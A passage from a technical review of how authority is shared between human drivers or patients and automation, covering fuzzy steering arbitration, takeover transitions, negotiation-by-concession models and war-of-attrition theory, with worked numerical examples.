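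The drivers also steered harder at the start of the lane change when the automation was helping, then eased off later. Jiang and colleagues tentatively attributed the harder steering to distrust. These tests involved little conflict because the researchers based the automation's path for each driver on that person's own earlier lane changes. Claims about how the rules would work in a serious conflict therefore still rest largely on what the designers intended.

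Zhou and colleagues use similar fuzzy rules, but instead of measuring conflict, they measure how far the actual steering departs from the best steering for the car as a whole, which a separate controller calculates. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't change the share of control as long as the car is being steered well. This seems a better trigger in principle, though it assumes that the separate controller correctly calculates good steering, including where the car should go. They tested it only with simulated drivers, citing the difficulty of repeating experiments with real ones.

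*Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a simpler trigger, the product of the driver's and the automation's steering angles, summed over a short period. If both steer the same way, the total is positive and the automation takes more control to relieve the driver. If they steer in opposite directions, the total is negative and the driver gets dominant authority. The index is crude because a driver who steers 1 degree left while the automation steers 10 degrees left counts as cooperating, even though they disagree about how sharply to turn.

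These triggers would have opposite effects in the pedestrian case, where the driver swerves right and the automation steers left. The product of the angles is negative, so the car would mostly follow the driver. Under Jiang and colleagues' rules, the high risk would shift authority towards the automation. Either shift, if large enough, would keep the car off the centre line, where equal weights left it. Which shift is safer depends on whether the driver or the automation is more likely to be mistaken in an emergency, and none of these measurements can establish that for a particular driver and pedestrian.

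### Handing back the wheel

In a takeover, the automation's authority must fall to zero as it returns the car to the driver. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* compares several ways to reduce it. A number α, running from 0 for full automation to 1 for full human control, scales the weight each side puts on deviations from the path. The driver's weight is α times its maximum, and the automation's is (1 − α) times its maximum. In the worked steering game, if both maximum weights were 5, the car's position would be 5α/6, moving steadily away from the automation's target as α rose.

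The researchers tried versions in which α jumped to 1 immediately, rose along a line or a curve, or stayed at one half during the transition. Their own version depends on how well the car is following the path:

α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁·ε_y + k₂·ε_ψ, 1)

The errors ε_y and ε_ψ are the car's distance from the path and its error in heading, and k₁ and k₂ set how much each counts. A driver who strays gets more help. Even a perfect driver has at most half the authority until the transition period ends. The driver then gets all of it, however badly they are driving, so authority still jumps at the end.

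In the simulations, the car travelled at 120 kilometres per hour and the transition lasted five seconds. Equal sharing cut the total error in a double lane change by about 11 per cent compared with an immediate handover, and the adaptive rule had the lowest error. Ten licensed drivers supplied data for the driver models by following a set path in a driving simulator, but none experienced a takeover. They were already attending to the road during recording, so the simulated drivers did not have the out-of-the-loop problem. The simulated driver and the automation also followed the same reference path, so the results apply to a driver who needs help but not to one who disagrees with the automation.

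### Carrying a load together

People who carry a table together can divide the pushing in many ways without changing where the table goes. Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Roles*, used this freedom to let a robot and a person exchange roles while moving a large object. The person's force indicates how far they agree with the planned movement, and the robot adjusts its share of the effort in response. The person can therefore change the roles at any time by pushing differently, and in that sense has final authority over them.

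Mörtl and colleagues compared two such schemes with a fixed-share scheme in tests with participants. Changing roles clearly improved objective measures of performance, but there was a trade-off with participants' ratings of the interaction. *Continuous adaptation makes for more natural interactions between robots and humans* (2015) reports that a robot that continuously adjusted its role, developed by Li's team in Singapore, also outperformed fixed-role schemes in a range of tasks.

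This is better evidence than a simulation with modelled people, but it is mainly about sharing effort. When the person chooses the destination and the robot does most of the pushing, the robot takes on work but gains no authority over where to go.

### Acting only when the policies are close

The rules so far compare forces or steering angles. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, compare habits, which makes their rule usable for choices such as routes. For each situation, the system records how often the person and the AI have chosen each action. These frequencies are the two policies, P and Q, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

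D = S((P + Q)/2) − ½·S(P) − ½·S(Q)

S is entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. D is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

The designer sets two thresholds. If D is at or below the lower one, the AI acts. If D is at or above the upper one, the human acts. Between the thresholds, the human acts with probability D. This random rule stands in for a real person's decision whether to step in. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó call the arrangement human arbitration because the human keeps final authority.

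How much authority that amounts to depends on the thresholds. Suppose there are two routes, B and C, and the person chooses B nine times out of ten. With thresholds of 0.20 and 0.85, which are among the values used in the simulations, the rule works like this:

| How often the AI chooses B | D | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | The AI |
| 30% | 0.30 | The human, with probability 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.53 | The human, with probability 0.53 |
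| Never | 0.76 | The human, with probability 0.76 |

Even if the AI never chose B, D would not reach 0.85, so this person is never certain to get their way. With an upper threshold of 0.51, another of the simulated values, the person would get every decision in the last two rows.

Comparing habits can also miss disagreements about a particular trip. If the person and the AI each choose B half the time, independently of each other, D is zero and the AI always acts, even though they would choose different routes on half of all occasions. A driver who usually takes B but has just seen a lorry blocking it has a good reason to depart from habit, but one unusual choice hardly changes a long record, so the driver would need a separate override.

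The evidence comes entirely from simulations with two states and two actions. The AI moves its policy towards whatever action the system carries out, while the simulated human adapts only when the two policies are already close. The policies usually still differed after 200 steps, but by 15,000 steps they coincided in most configurations. Once they coincided, the AI took nearly all the actions. A driver who made four route choices a day would take about ten years to make 15,000.

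### Assistance or equal authority

One objection to these rules is that most of them give way to the person in a real conflict. The driver becomes dominant when steering is opposed, a takeover always ends with the driver in full control, and the decision returns to the human when the policies differ enough. An automated system that has authority only while the person agrees with it has very little real authority. The fuzzy rules are a partial exception because they can favour the automation when risk is high, but those of Jiang and colleagues also favour the driver in low-risk disputes.

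Engineers designed these systems to assist the driver. Jiang and colleagues set out to reduce the driver's workload and keep the car safe while respecting the driver's intentions, and they warn that drivers resent and resist too much intervention when the risk is low. By that standard, the automation should yield to an alert driver who wants a different path. This argument seems right for steering, where there is rarely a good reason for the automation to override the driver unless there is danger. It is less convincing for the choice of route, where the automation may have data on a closed road several kilometres ahead that the driver may not know about.

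In *A Concept for Human-Machine Negotiation in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Rothfuss, Schmidt and colleagues want an "emancipated" assistance system that takes part in decisions, which they regard as a step from shared control to cooperative control. They expect drivers to accept such a system more readily if it is modelled on how people negotiate with each other. In *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020) pursue the same aim with a model in which the person and the automation explicitly decide together, instead of leaving the decision to a control weight.

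## Theory: negotiation by concession before a deadline

The Nash bargaining solution leaves routes B and C tied, and it does not describe how a driver and an automated system would arrive at either. Negotiation theory models that process. Each side first asks for the option it likes best, lowers its demands as time runs out, and settles when their demands meet. In a car approaching a junction, the two sides have only a few seconds to do this.

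### Why models made for software agents fail with people

Computer scientists developed most negotiation models for software agents, such as programs that trade goods or keep ships from colliding. The designer can program every side, so the models make assumptions that do not hold when one side is a human driver.

Many of these models have the two sides take turns. *A Strategic Negotiations Model with Applications to an International Crisis* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1993) uses an imaginary hijacking in which Israel and the hijackers bargain over how many of 800 prisoners Israel will release. In each period one side makes a proposal, and the other accepts it, rejects it or opts out, for example by storming the aircraft. A side that rejects a proposal must make the next one. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's at every point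 the game could reach. Kraus and Wilkenfeld proved that, under their assumptions about how delay hurts or benefits each side, any agreement comes in the first or second period, because each side can work out beforehand how the later bargaining would go.

A driver cannot negotiate like this. The calculation requires each side to know the other's preferences and to reason many steps deep about how the other will respond. Rothfuß cites experiments suggesting that people reason about three steps deep at most. Drivers also do not take turns. They may tap a route on a screen at any moment, or do nothing for several seconds while they look at the traffic.

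Software agents usually also have a conflict deal, an outcome they have all accepted in advance in case the deadline passes without agreement. A driver and a car would need one for every junction, before it was clear what they would disagree about. Rothfuß considers this impossible if the two sides are to count as equals. The choice of conflict deal would also favour one of them, just as the fallback does in Nash's theory.

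Another difficulty is that people communicate little. Programs can exchange many offers quickly and learn about each other from them, but a driver choosing among four routes can make at most three concessions after naming a favourite. Some agents avoid the need to learn by copying the other side's concessions, a strategy called tit-for-tat, but two sides that each wait for the other to concede first may never agree.

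### The rules of the adaptive negotiation model

Rothfuß's adaptive negotiation model keeps the general structure of these models and changes the parts that do not suit people. An earlier version by Rothfuß and colleagues had already replaced turn-taking with an asynchronous protocol, which lets either side make an offer at any time.

1. **Utilities.** Each side gives every option a utility, for instance a weighted sum of the fuel and the time that a route saves. No two options may have the same utility for the same side, and the utilities stay fixed during the negotiation.
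2. **First offers.** Each side names its favourite option. If they name the same one, the dispute is over. Otherwise the clock starts, and the two sides have until a deadline T to agree.
3. **No withdrawal.** Every offer stays open. A driver who offers B after A is now willing to take either.
4. **Acceptance.** A side accepts as soon as the other has offered something worth at least as much to it as its own current offer. Since each side works down its own list of preferences, they agree on the first option that both have offered.
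5. **Concession.** Each side has a target utility that falls over time, and it offers the least valuable option that still meets the target.

The target utility at time t is

u_t = u_max · (1 − (t/T)^(1/e))

where u_max is the utility of the side's favourite option and e is its concession rate. With e = 1 the target falls in a straight line. Below 1 it stays high for most of the time and drops near the deadline, and above 1 it drops early. Halfway to the deadline, the target is 50 per cent of its maximum if e is 1, about 97 per cent if e is 0.2 and about 29 per cent if e is 2.

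Solving the formula for t gives the moment at which a side offers an option of utility u:

t = T · (1 − u/u_max)^e

The timing of concessions therefore depends on only two things, how much a side values each option and how stubborn it is.

Fixed utilities are restrictive because the value of a manoeuvre can change as the car approaches an obstacle. Rothfuß also investigated utilities that vary with time, but these can make one side want to withdraw an earlier offer, and they make agreement harder to guarantee.

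### Negotiating over the four routes

For the study of how people give way, Rothfuß used a slightly different target, which falls to the utility of the least-liked option at the deadline instead of to zero. The deadline was 12 seconds, allowing three seconds for each of the four options. With utilities between 7 and 1, the target is

u_t = 7 − 6 · (t/12)^(1/e)

Routes A to D are again worth 7, 5, 3 and 1 to the driver and 1, 3, 5 and 7 to the automation. In this example, the driver's concession rate is 0.2, close to the average that Rothfuß measured in people. The table shows when each side makes its offers after naming its favourite.

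| Side | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, e = 0.2 | B at 9.6 s | C at 11.1 s | D at 12 s |
| Automation, e = 1 | C at 4.0 s | B at 8.0 s | A at 12 s |
| Automation, e = 0.1 | C at 10.8 s | B at 11.5 s | A at 12 s |

Against the automation with e = 1, the automation offers C and then B. The driver could accept B at 8 seconds but keeps asking for A until 9.6 seconds, when the driver's target falls to 5. They then settle on B, which is worth 5 to the driver and 3 to the automation.

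If the automation's rate is 0.1, the driver concedes first, offering B at 9.6 seconds while the automation is still proposing D. The automation offers C at 10.8 seconds, and the driver accepts it at 11.1 seconds. The driver now gets 3 and the automation gets 5. The routes and the utilities each side assigns to them are the same as before, so the automation gained two units only by conceding later.

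In this example, the concession rates determine the outcome that Nash's theory left to a coin toss. A designer who sets the automation's rate decides which side will usually win, much as the designer of a steering game does by setting a weight.

The example also shows that the model is weak as a theory of how rational negotiators would behave. If the driver's rate is 0.2, the automation does best with a rate slightly below 0.2, but if the automation's rate is 0.1, the driver does best by going below 0.1. Each side gains by undercutting the other, and nothing in the concession formula prevents this. As both rates approach zero, all the concessions shift to the last fraction of a second, when a person has no time to react. Rothfuß's formula describes how the two sides concede, but he does not derive it from an equilibrium.

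### The guarantee of an agreement

The model has no conflict deal, so something else must ensure that the negotiation ends. Rothfuß proves that the two sides always agree before the deadline if they follow the original target formula and, after their first offers, never make offers at the same moment.

The main step of the proof concerns each side's least-liked option. The original target reaches zero only at the deadline, so the automation must offer its least-liked option before then if that option has any utility above zero. By that time it has offered every option on the list, including the one the driver named first, so the two sides must have agreed.

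The only way to reach the deadline without agreement is for both sides to have an option worth exactly zero that they have not yet offered. Each would then offer it at time T. Rothfuß's condition on timing excludes this, because it forbids the two offers from coinciding:

(1 − u_H/u_max,H)^(e_H) ≠ (1 − u_A/u_max,A)^(e_A)

The subscripts H and A stand for the human and the automation. The condition must hold for every pair of options other than the two favourites. Multiplying each expression by T gives the time of an offer. If both sides had an option worth zero, both expressions would equal 1 for those options and the condition would fail.

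Simultaneous concessions can leave the choice of route unsettled even well before the deadline. Suppose the driver and the automation both have a rate of 1 in the four-route dispute. Under the study's version of the formula, the driver offers B and the automation offers C at 4 seconds, so there is still no agreement. At 8 seconds the driver offers C and the automation simultaneously offers B. Both sides have now offered both routes. The driver prefers B and the automation prefers C, but the rules do not specify which to take. With only routes A and D available, the same problem would arise at the deadline, when each side would offer the other's preferred route.

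Rothfuß considers it nearly impossible for a person and a machine to make offers at exactly the same moment. However, a computer checks for offers at intervals, so the proof, which assumes continuous time, does not strictly cover a real system. The software needs a rule for ordering nearly simultaneous offers. Rothfuß also advises designers to give the automation's lowest-ranked option a utility above zero, so that the automation always concedes in the end.

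With that advice, the guarantee holds as long as the automation follows the concession formula, even if the driver follows no formula. A driver who names A and then stops paying attention will still have an agreement before the deadline.

### Estimating the other side's concession rate

Given the driver's concession rate, the automation could predict how the negotiation would end and choose its own rate accordingly. Rothfuß uses Bayesian learning to estimate the driver's rate. The automation starts with a list of equally probable hypotheses about the driver and updates their probabilities as it observes the driver's actions.

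Suppose, for simplicity, that the automation already knows the driver's utilities and considers four possible rates: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Under the study's formula, a driver with these rates would offer B at 10.8, 9.6, 6.9 and 4.0 seconds respectively. At each update, Bayes' rule multiplies each rate's probability by the likelihood of the observed offer under that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Rothfuß sets the likelihood to 1 if the rate predicts the driver's current offer exactly, and to 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of the rates, weighted by their probabilities.

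| Time | Driver's current offer | Rates still possible | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 s | A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 8 s | A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 9.7 s | B | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Most of the learning about the driver's concession rate happens before the driver has conceded anything. A driver who still wants A after 8 seconds cannot have a rate of 0.5 or 1, so the system can rule out those rates without receiving an offer. This partly makes up for how seldom people make offers.

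The all-or-nothing rule is quick, but a single mistimed offer can make it fail. If a driver whose usual rate is 0.2 happens to offer B at 9.0 seconds, about half a second early, the probability of every hypothesis left in the table falls to zero. Rothfuß prevents this by redistributing some probability to all the hypotheses, including those already ruled out, before each update, and found that 10 per cent worked well. With this change, the estimate would jump to 0.5, the only rate that predicts an offer of B at 9.0 seconds. It would return to 0.2 if the driver was still offering B after 9.8 seconds, because a driver with a rate of 0.5 would have moved on to C by then.

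In practice the automation does not know the driver's utilities and has to estimate them at the same time. A late concession may then mean that the driver is stubborn or dislikes the next option. A driver who values the routes at 7, 3, 2 and 1 and has a rate of 1 offers B at 8 seconds and C at 10 seconds. A driver with the original utilities of 7, 5, 3 and 1 and a rate of 0.37 also offers B at 8 seconds, and offers C at 10.3 seconds. This difference is too small to tell the two drivers apart reliably, because people vary by more than that in how fast they press a button.

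The automation can gather more evidence by observing the same driver at several junctions. In a simulation by Rothfuß and colleagues, each side could also mark an offer with one of three intensity levels to show how strongly it was holding on to that option. The estimates improved most when the other side changed either its offer or its intensity.

Both methods still assume that the driver follows the model and differs from the automation only in the values of a few parameters. If the driver concedes for some other reason, such as noticing a lorry, the automation will treat the concession as evidence of how stubborn the driver is.

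### How the automation adapts

Given its estimate, the automation can simulate the rest of the negotiation for each rate it might adopt. Rothfuß's adaptation rule chooses the rate that maximises

u_final · β^(t_final)

where u_final is the automation's utility from the predicted agreement and t_final is the time of that agreement as a fraction of the deadline. The designer sets β between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the more the automation sacrifices for a quick settlement.

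Against the driver with a rate of 0.2, the automation can get route C, worth 5, at 11.1 seconds by choosing a rate below 0.2. A higher rate gets it route B, worth 3, at 9.6 seconds at the earliest. With β = 0.8, these outcomes are worth about 4.1 and 2.5, so the automation should choose the lower rate. The earlier agreement would be better only if β were below about 0.014, because the driver concedes so slowly that either agreement comes late. If several rates do equally well, the automation takes the highest, so it resists no more than it needs to.

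It does not switch to the new rate all at once. The update is

e_new = e_old + α · (e* − e_old)

where e* is the best rate and α depends on how certain the estimate is. For a single estimated parameter with standard deviation σ, α is 1 − σ/r, or zero if that would be negative. The designer's choice of r sets how much uncertainty the automation tolerates. With σ = 0.05 and r = 0.3, α is 0.83, so an automation with a rate of 1 that is aiming for 0.1 moves to 0.25. If σ were 0.3 or more, it would not move at all.

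Rothfuß recommends that the automation adapt slowly, perhaps only between negotiations, because the driver may be adapting too. If both change quickly, each will be estimating behaviour that the other has already changed.

The simulation by Rothfuß and colleagues shows how much adaptation can matter. A car in a grid of streets could turn left, go straight on or turn right. Turning right was the fastest way to the destination but had the longest delay at the junction, while going straight on had none. The simulated automation's utility depended only on the total time and the simulated driver's only on the delay at the junction. Both began with a concession rate of 1. Without adaptation, they agreed to go straight on, which was the driver's preferred option. When the automation adapted during the negotiation, it conceded less, and the driver eventually accepted the right turn. This reduced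 the driver's utility from 1 to 0.2 and raised the automation's from 0.57 to 1.

The right turn got the car to its destination sooner, but the adaptation rule responded only to the driver's willingness to give way. It would have worked just as well for an automation with outdated traffic data. Under this rule, a side gains authority by predicting its partner well, which has little to do with choosing good routes. As in Zhao and Zhu's simulation, the driver also followed the same formula that the automation used to predict the driver's behaviour.

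### Who has the last word

Agreement is guaranteed because the automation offers every option before the deadline, and a driver can exploit this. With the original target formula and a 12-second deadline, the automation offers route A at 10.3 seconds if its rate is 1, at 11.6 seconds if its rate is 0.2, and at 11.8 seconds if its rate is 0.1. A driver who names A and then waits therefore always gets A, with a utility of 7, and reducing the rate from 1 to 0.1 only makes the driver wait 1.5 seconds longer.

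Because the automation always concedes in the end, a driver who refuses to concede cannot lose the negotiation and effectively has final authority. Rothfuß therefore places the model between equal authority and human leadership, and acknowledges that a person could presumably exploit the automation's eventual concession.

Adapting to the driver can make matters worse for the automation. Suppose its hypotheses include a driver who never concedes, and it has correctly identified one. It then predicts that it will end up with A whatever it does. Because the factor β makes an early A better than a late one, it raises its concession rate. If it can choose rates between 0.1 and 0.5, it picks 0.5 and gives in at 11.1 seconds. If instead the slowest driver among its hypotheses concedes at a rate of 0.1, as in the automation that Rothfuß designed for the driving simulator, it will keep predicting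 a concession that never comes.

Drivers who exploit this can end up worse off. In the earlier example, only the automation had data on the delay that made route A three minutes slower than route B. A driver who has learned to wait until the automation concedes gets route A and arrives later. The automation's resistance was the only sign of a problem with A, and a driver who knows the automation will always give in has less reason to pay attention to that resistance.

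A designer could instead let the automation make the final decision, by having it stop conceding and carry out its own choice at the deadline. Rothfuß considers this reasonable for matters of comfort, but holds that regulation and ethics allow only the human to make the final decision when the consequences are serious. In those cases, negotiation can at most give the person a reason to think again before insisting.

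### Negotiating a path step by step

Some disputes have no junction to serve as a deadline. In *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*, Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann considered a hospital robot called HoLLiE that accompanies patients to examination rooms. The patient leans on a rest attached to the robot's arm, so the two have to stay close together. Both are going to the same room, but the patient may want to cut a corner while the robot keeps to the right of the corridor.

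The patient cannot easily describe a whole path in advance, so the patient and robot negotiate over motion primitives, which are short stretches of movement with a given speed and rate of turning. The patient makes offers by pushing or pulling on the robot's arm. A sensor in the robot's shoulder measures the force, and the robot treats it like joystick input, so a forward push is a request to speed up and a sideways push is a request to turn. A negotiation begins whenever the force exceeds a threshold. Each negotiation settles only the next stretch of movement, and together they produce a shared path.

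Schneider and colleagues made the robot's concessions depend on the patient's behaviour rather than on an invented deadline for each stretch, because they expected different patients to want different deadlines. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, the robot would concede little to a patient who conceded little, which could lead to deadlock. Their strategy, reciprocal tit-for-tat, instead has the robot concede more when the patient concedes less.

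The robot judges how stubborn the patient is by giving each recent step a score:

| Change in the force | Robot kept to its own path | Robot moved towards the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Force fell | −2 | −1 |
| Force stayed about the same | 0 | No score given |
| Force rose | +1 | +2 |

If the force falls although the robot has not moved closer, the patient seems to have given way. If it rises even as the robot approaches, the patient seems very determined. The robot adds up the scores over the last l steps to get a total M. If M is negative, the robot follows its own preferred movement. Otherwise, at the highest sensitivity setting, it gives up a share of its utility equal to (M/2l)². With a total of 10 over ten steps, the robot gives up a quarter of its utility. With the maximum of 20, it gives up all of it and moves as the patient demands. Because the ratio is squared, mild resistance has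 little effect.

Schneider and colleagues argue that the patient and the robot always reach an agreement. Even if the patient concedes nothing, the score rises until the robot does what the patient wants, which takes at most l steps. The argument assumes that both are heading in the same general direction. It also seems to have a gap, because under the scoring table a patient who pulls steadily, with a force above the threshold but not rising, scores zero for as long as the robot keeps to its own path. A steady pull alone would therefore not make the robot yield.

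They tested the method in simulation with three patients who differed in how readily they conceded. The table shows how far each side deviated, on average, from its preferred path.

| Simulated patient | Patient's deviation | Robot's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 9.8 cm | 34.5 cm |
| Yields moderately | 23.5 cm | 27.7 cm |
| Yields readily | 57.8 cm | 8.3 cm |

The robot took over the lead from the patient as the patient became more willing to follow, without anyone having to assign the roles. As with the four routes, a person who refuses to concede largely gets their way. Here the designers intended this, because they regard respect for the patient's wishes as part of good care.

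A real patient may be harder for the robot to interpret. The simulated patients planned their movements with the same algorithm as the robot and pushed only to go somewhere else. Someone recovering from a hip operation also leans on the arm for support, and a stumble could produce the same rising force as a demand to turn. Schneider and colleagues identify the reliability of this signal as something to test with people.

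## Theory: the war of attrition, in which each side tries to outwait the other

Under the concession formula, each side is tempted to give way slightly later than the other. The war of attrition models this temptation. Waiting hurts both sides, either can end the dispute at any time by giving way, and whichever side holds out longer gets its choice.

### Contests between animals

The model comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, considered displays, contests in which two animals threaten each other without fighting until one leaves. The winner gets a prize worth v, such as a territory, and both animals are worse off the longer the contest lasts.

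Maynard Smith looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare variants cannot displace once a whole population follows it. No fixed waiting time has this property. If every animal waits equally long, a variant that waits slightly longer always wins. If they all wait so long that the cost exceeds half the prize, a variant that leaves at once does better than they do. The stable strategy is to choose at random the cost x at which to give up, with probability density

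p(x) = (1/v)·exp(−x/v)

The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) prove that the only stable strategy is to have the same chance of leaving in any given second, however long the animal has already stayed. With a prize worth 3 and a cost of 0.5 a second, that chance is one in six. A rival's expected gain from waiting another second is then 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, which equals the cost of waiting, so each animal's average net gain from the contest is zero.

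Maynard Smith also argued that an animal gains nothing by showing how long it will continue. A rival that learns the wait will be short can outlast it, and if bluffing were possible, every animal would threaten to stay for ever. This is awkward for a designer who wants automation to be transparent, because a car that displayed the time left before it conceded would encourage the driver to keep waiting.

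### A threshold for giving way

In Maynard Smith's model, both animals know what the prize is worth. Rothfuß uses a later form of the game, in which each side knows only its own utilities, and generalises the cost of waiting (the disagreement cost) to any smoothly rising function c(t). Both sides have the same cost function and know it.

Suppose two routes remain and each side prefers a different one. Let d be what a side loses by conceding, so d is 3 for a driver who values the routes at 7 and 4. Neither side knows the other's loss, but both know the distribution it comes from, which has density f(s), and F(s) is the probability that the loss is below s. Each side picks a threshold τ, the time at which it will concede if the other has not already.

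A side with more to lose should wait longer. If both sides use the same rule, a driver who is still waiting at τ(d) can infer that the automation's loss is at least d. Over the next short interval Δτ, the automation will give way if its loss lies between d and d + Δd. Given that it has not yet conceded, the probability of this is f(d)·Δd/(1 − F(d)). The driver should stop waiting when the expected gain from the next interval equals its cost:

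d · f(d)/(1 − F(d)) · Δd = c′(τ) · Δτ

The right-hand side is the rise in the disagreement cost. Adding up both sides from a loss of zero, for which the wait is also zero, gives the threshold:

c(τ) = ∫₀^d s · f(s)/(1 − F(s)) ds

Suppose, for example, that losses follow a Rayleigh distribution with scale 2, whose density is zero at a loss of zero, peaks at 2 and then declines. Then f(s) = (s/4)·exp(−s²/8) and 1 − F(s) = exp(−s²/8), so the ratio f/(1 − F) is s/4 and the integral is d³/12. With c(t) = 0.5t, this gives τ = d³/6.

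| Loss from conceding | Wait before giving in | Chance that the other side gives in first | Average gain over conceding at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 s | 39% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 4.5 s | 68% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 10.7 s | 86% | 1.61 |

At 1.3 seconds, the automation has a one in four chance of giving way in the next second. For a driver with a loss of 3, waiting that second is therefore worth 0.75, more than the 0.5 the driver loses by waiting. By 4.5 seconds the chance has fallen to one in six, so another second is worth only 0.5 and the driver stops waiting.

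Neither side can gain by changing only its own threshold, so the rule is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The sides are no longer tempted to undercut each other, because holding out longer now carries a penalty. Unlike the animals in Maynard Smith's model, both sides also gain on average, because a side with little at stake leaves early.

### What decides who wins

Under this rule, the side with the larger loss always wins. If both sides' losses come from the same distribution, each side wins half the time, in the disputes that matter more to it than to the other side. This is a good description of what equal authority ought to produce.

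However, it depends on measuring a person's losses and a machine's on the same scale, which the Nash bargaining solution did not require. If a designer doubles all the automation's utilities, a loss of 2 becomes 4 and the car waits 10.7 seconds instead of 1.3. The car then wins many more disputes, although its information about the roads is no better.

The cost function has a similar effect. Rothfuß suggests that by the deadline the cost should roughly equal the gap between the automation's best and worst options. With utilities from 7 to 1 and a deadline of 12 seconds, a cost of 0.5 a second meets this rule exactly, as does c(t) = t²/24, which is low at first and climbs steeply later. With the second function, the waits for losses of 2, 3 and 4 become 4.0, 7.3 and 11.3 seconds. Rothfuß calls such a steep rise a soft deadline because it presses both sides to settle but lets them continue.

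The model assumes that both sides bear the same cost of waiting and know what it is. This is one of its weakest assumptions, because the automation's cost is a number in a program, whereas the driver's must be a real burden such as irritation or divided attention. A driver whose car is still rolling smoothly towards the junction may barely feel that burden.

### More than two options

With four routes, a side that gives way on its favourite may have to give way again. *The n-Stage War of Attrition and its Inverse Game* (Rothfuß, Tanaka and colleagues, 2020) models this case as a war of attrition in stages, each of which ends when one side offers a new option. The loss d in each stage is the drop in utility from a side's current offer to its next-best option. With four options, there are at most three stages.

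Each concession changes what the sides believe. The side that conceded knows that the other was willing to wait longer, so the other's loss must be larger than its own was. It therefore discards the smaller losses from the distribution and calculates a new threshold. If it concedes at time t, after giving up a total of D in a run of concessions, its further wait τ satisfies

c(t + τ) − c(t) = ∫₀^d s · f(D + s)/(1 − F(D + s)) ds

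In the Rayleigh example, the further wait is d³/6 + D·d²/4. The winner of a stage can work out how much the other side has just given up. But Rothfuß treats a side's successive losses as independent, so the winner learns nothing from this about the other side's next loss and keeps its old threshold.

Suppose routes A to D are worth 7, 5, 3 and 1 to the driver, and 1, 2, 3 and 7 to the automation. The driver loses 2 with each concession, while the automation would lose 4 with its first, from D to C. The driver offers B at 1.3 seconds, C at 4.7 seconds and D at 10.0 seconds. The car takes D, because the automation would not have offered C until 10.7 seconds.

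For both the driver and the automation, the best and worst routes differ by six units. The driver loses all six units because the driver's losses come in small steps, while the automation's first loss is large. By then the disagreement cost has reached 5, so the driver would have done much better by accepting D at the start.

This happens because each side treats the current stage as the last. A driver who offers B acts as though B will settle the matter. Rothfuß assumes this partly because people do not plan far ahead in such games, and partly because the full problem has no neat solution. With more than three options, even solving it numerically becomes almost unmanageable.

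Given this short horizon, Rothfuß presents the strategies as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is optimal given its current beliefs, which it updates based on what the other side does. A player who looked further ahead could still gain by choosing a different strategy.

Even within a single stage, the winner's rule does not seem quite optimal. After the driver offers B, the driver's threshold depends on a new loss and an updated belief about the automation. Under this threshold, a driver who has said nothing more by 4.7 seconds has about one chance in eight of giving way in the next second. For an automation with a loss of 4, the expected gain from waiting that second is 0.5, which equals the cost of waiting, and the gain is smaller after that. The automation should therefore give way at 4.7 seconds, but its rule keeps it waiting until 10.7 seconds. The multi-option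 version is thus better read as a plausible rule of behaviour than as a full account of rational play.

### Learning what a driver stands to lose

The theory assumes that each side knows how the other's losses are distributed. A car has no such information about its driver, so Rothfuß has the automation start by assuming either that all losses in some range are equally likely or that the driver's losses resemble its own. The automation then uses the threshold formula to calculate the driver's loss from the time at which the driver gives way. In the two-route example, giving way at 4.5 seconds implies a loss of 3, which the automation adds to its record with the same weight as each earlier observation. If the automation gives way first, it can infer only that the driver's loss was above a certain level.

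This inference is accurate only if the automation correctly assumes how much the driver minds waiting. A driver with a loss of 6 who minds waiting twice as much as assumed would also give way at 4.5 seconds. The automation would then record a loss of 3 and underestimate how much the route mattered to the driver.

### When the two sides play different roles

So far both sides have used the same rule. Rothfuß describes the equilibrium as unique because each loss leads to exactly one threshold, but that argument does not exclude equilibria in which the two sides use different rules. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, proved that when the players belong to visibly different groups, as a person and a car do, there is a continuum of such equilibria, even if both groups' losses have the same distribution.

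In the solution to Nalebuff and Riley's equations for the Rayleigh example, the loss at which the driver gives way exceeds the loss at which the automation gives way by the same amount, k, at every moment. The shared rule is the case k = 0. The table compares it with k = 2, which makes the driver timid and the automation aggressive.

| Loss from conceding | Either side's wait, k = 0 | Driver's wait, k = 2 | Automation's wait, k = 2 |
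|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 s | 0 s | 3.3 s |
| 3 | 4.5 s | 0.7 s | 9.0 s |
| 4 | 10.7 s | 3.3 s | 18.7 s |

With k = 2, the driver wins only if the driver's loss exceeds the automation's by more than 2 units, which happens in about 14 per cent of disputes. The driver's best response to automation that holds out is to give in quickly, which in turn makes holding out the automation's best response. Reversing the roles gives an equally good equilibrium in which the driver usually wins.

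Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, found that when both sides have complete information, the game always has asymmetric equilibria without randomness, whatever the time horizon. In such an equilibrium, one side may yield at once because it expects the other to hold out.

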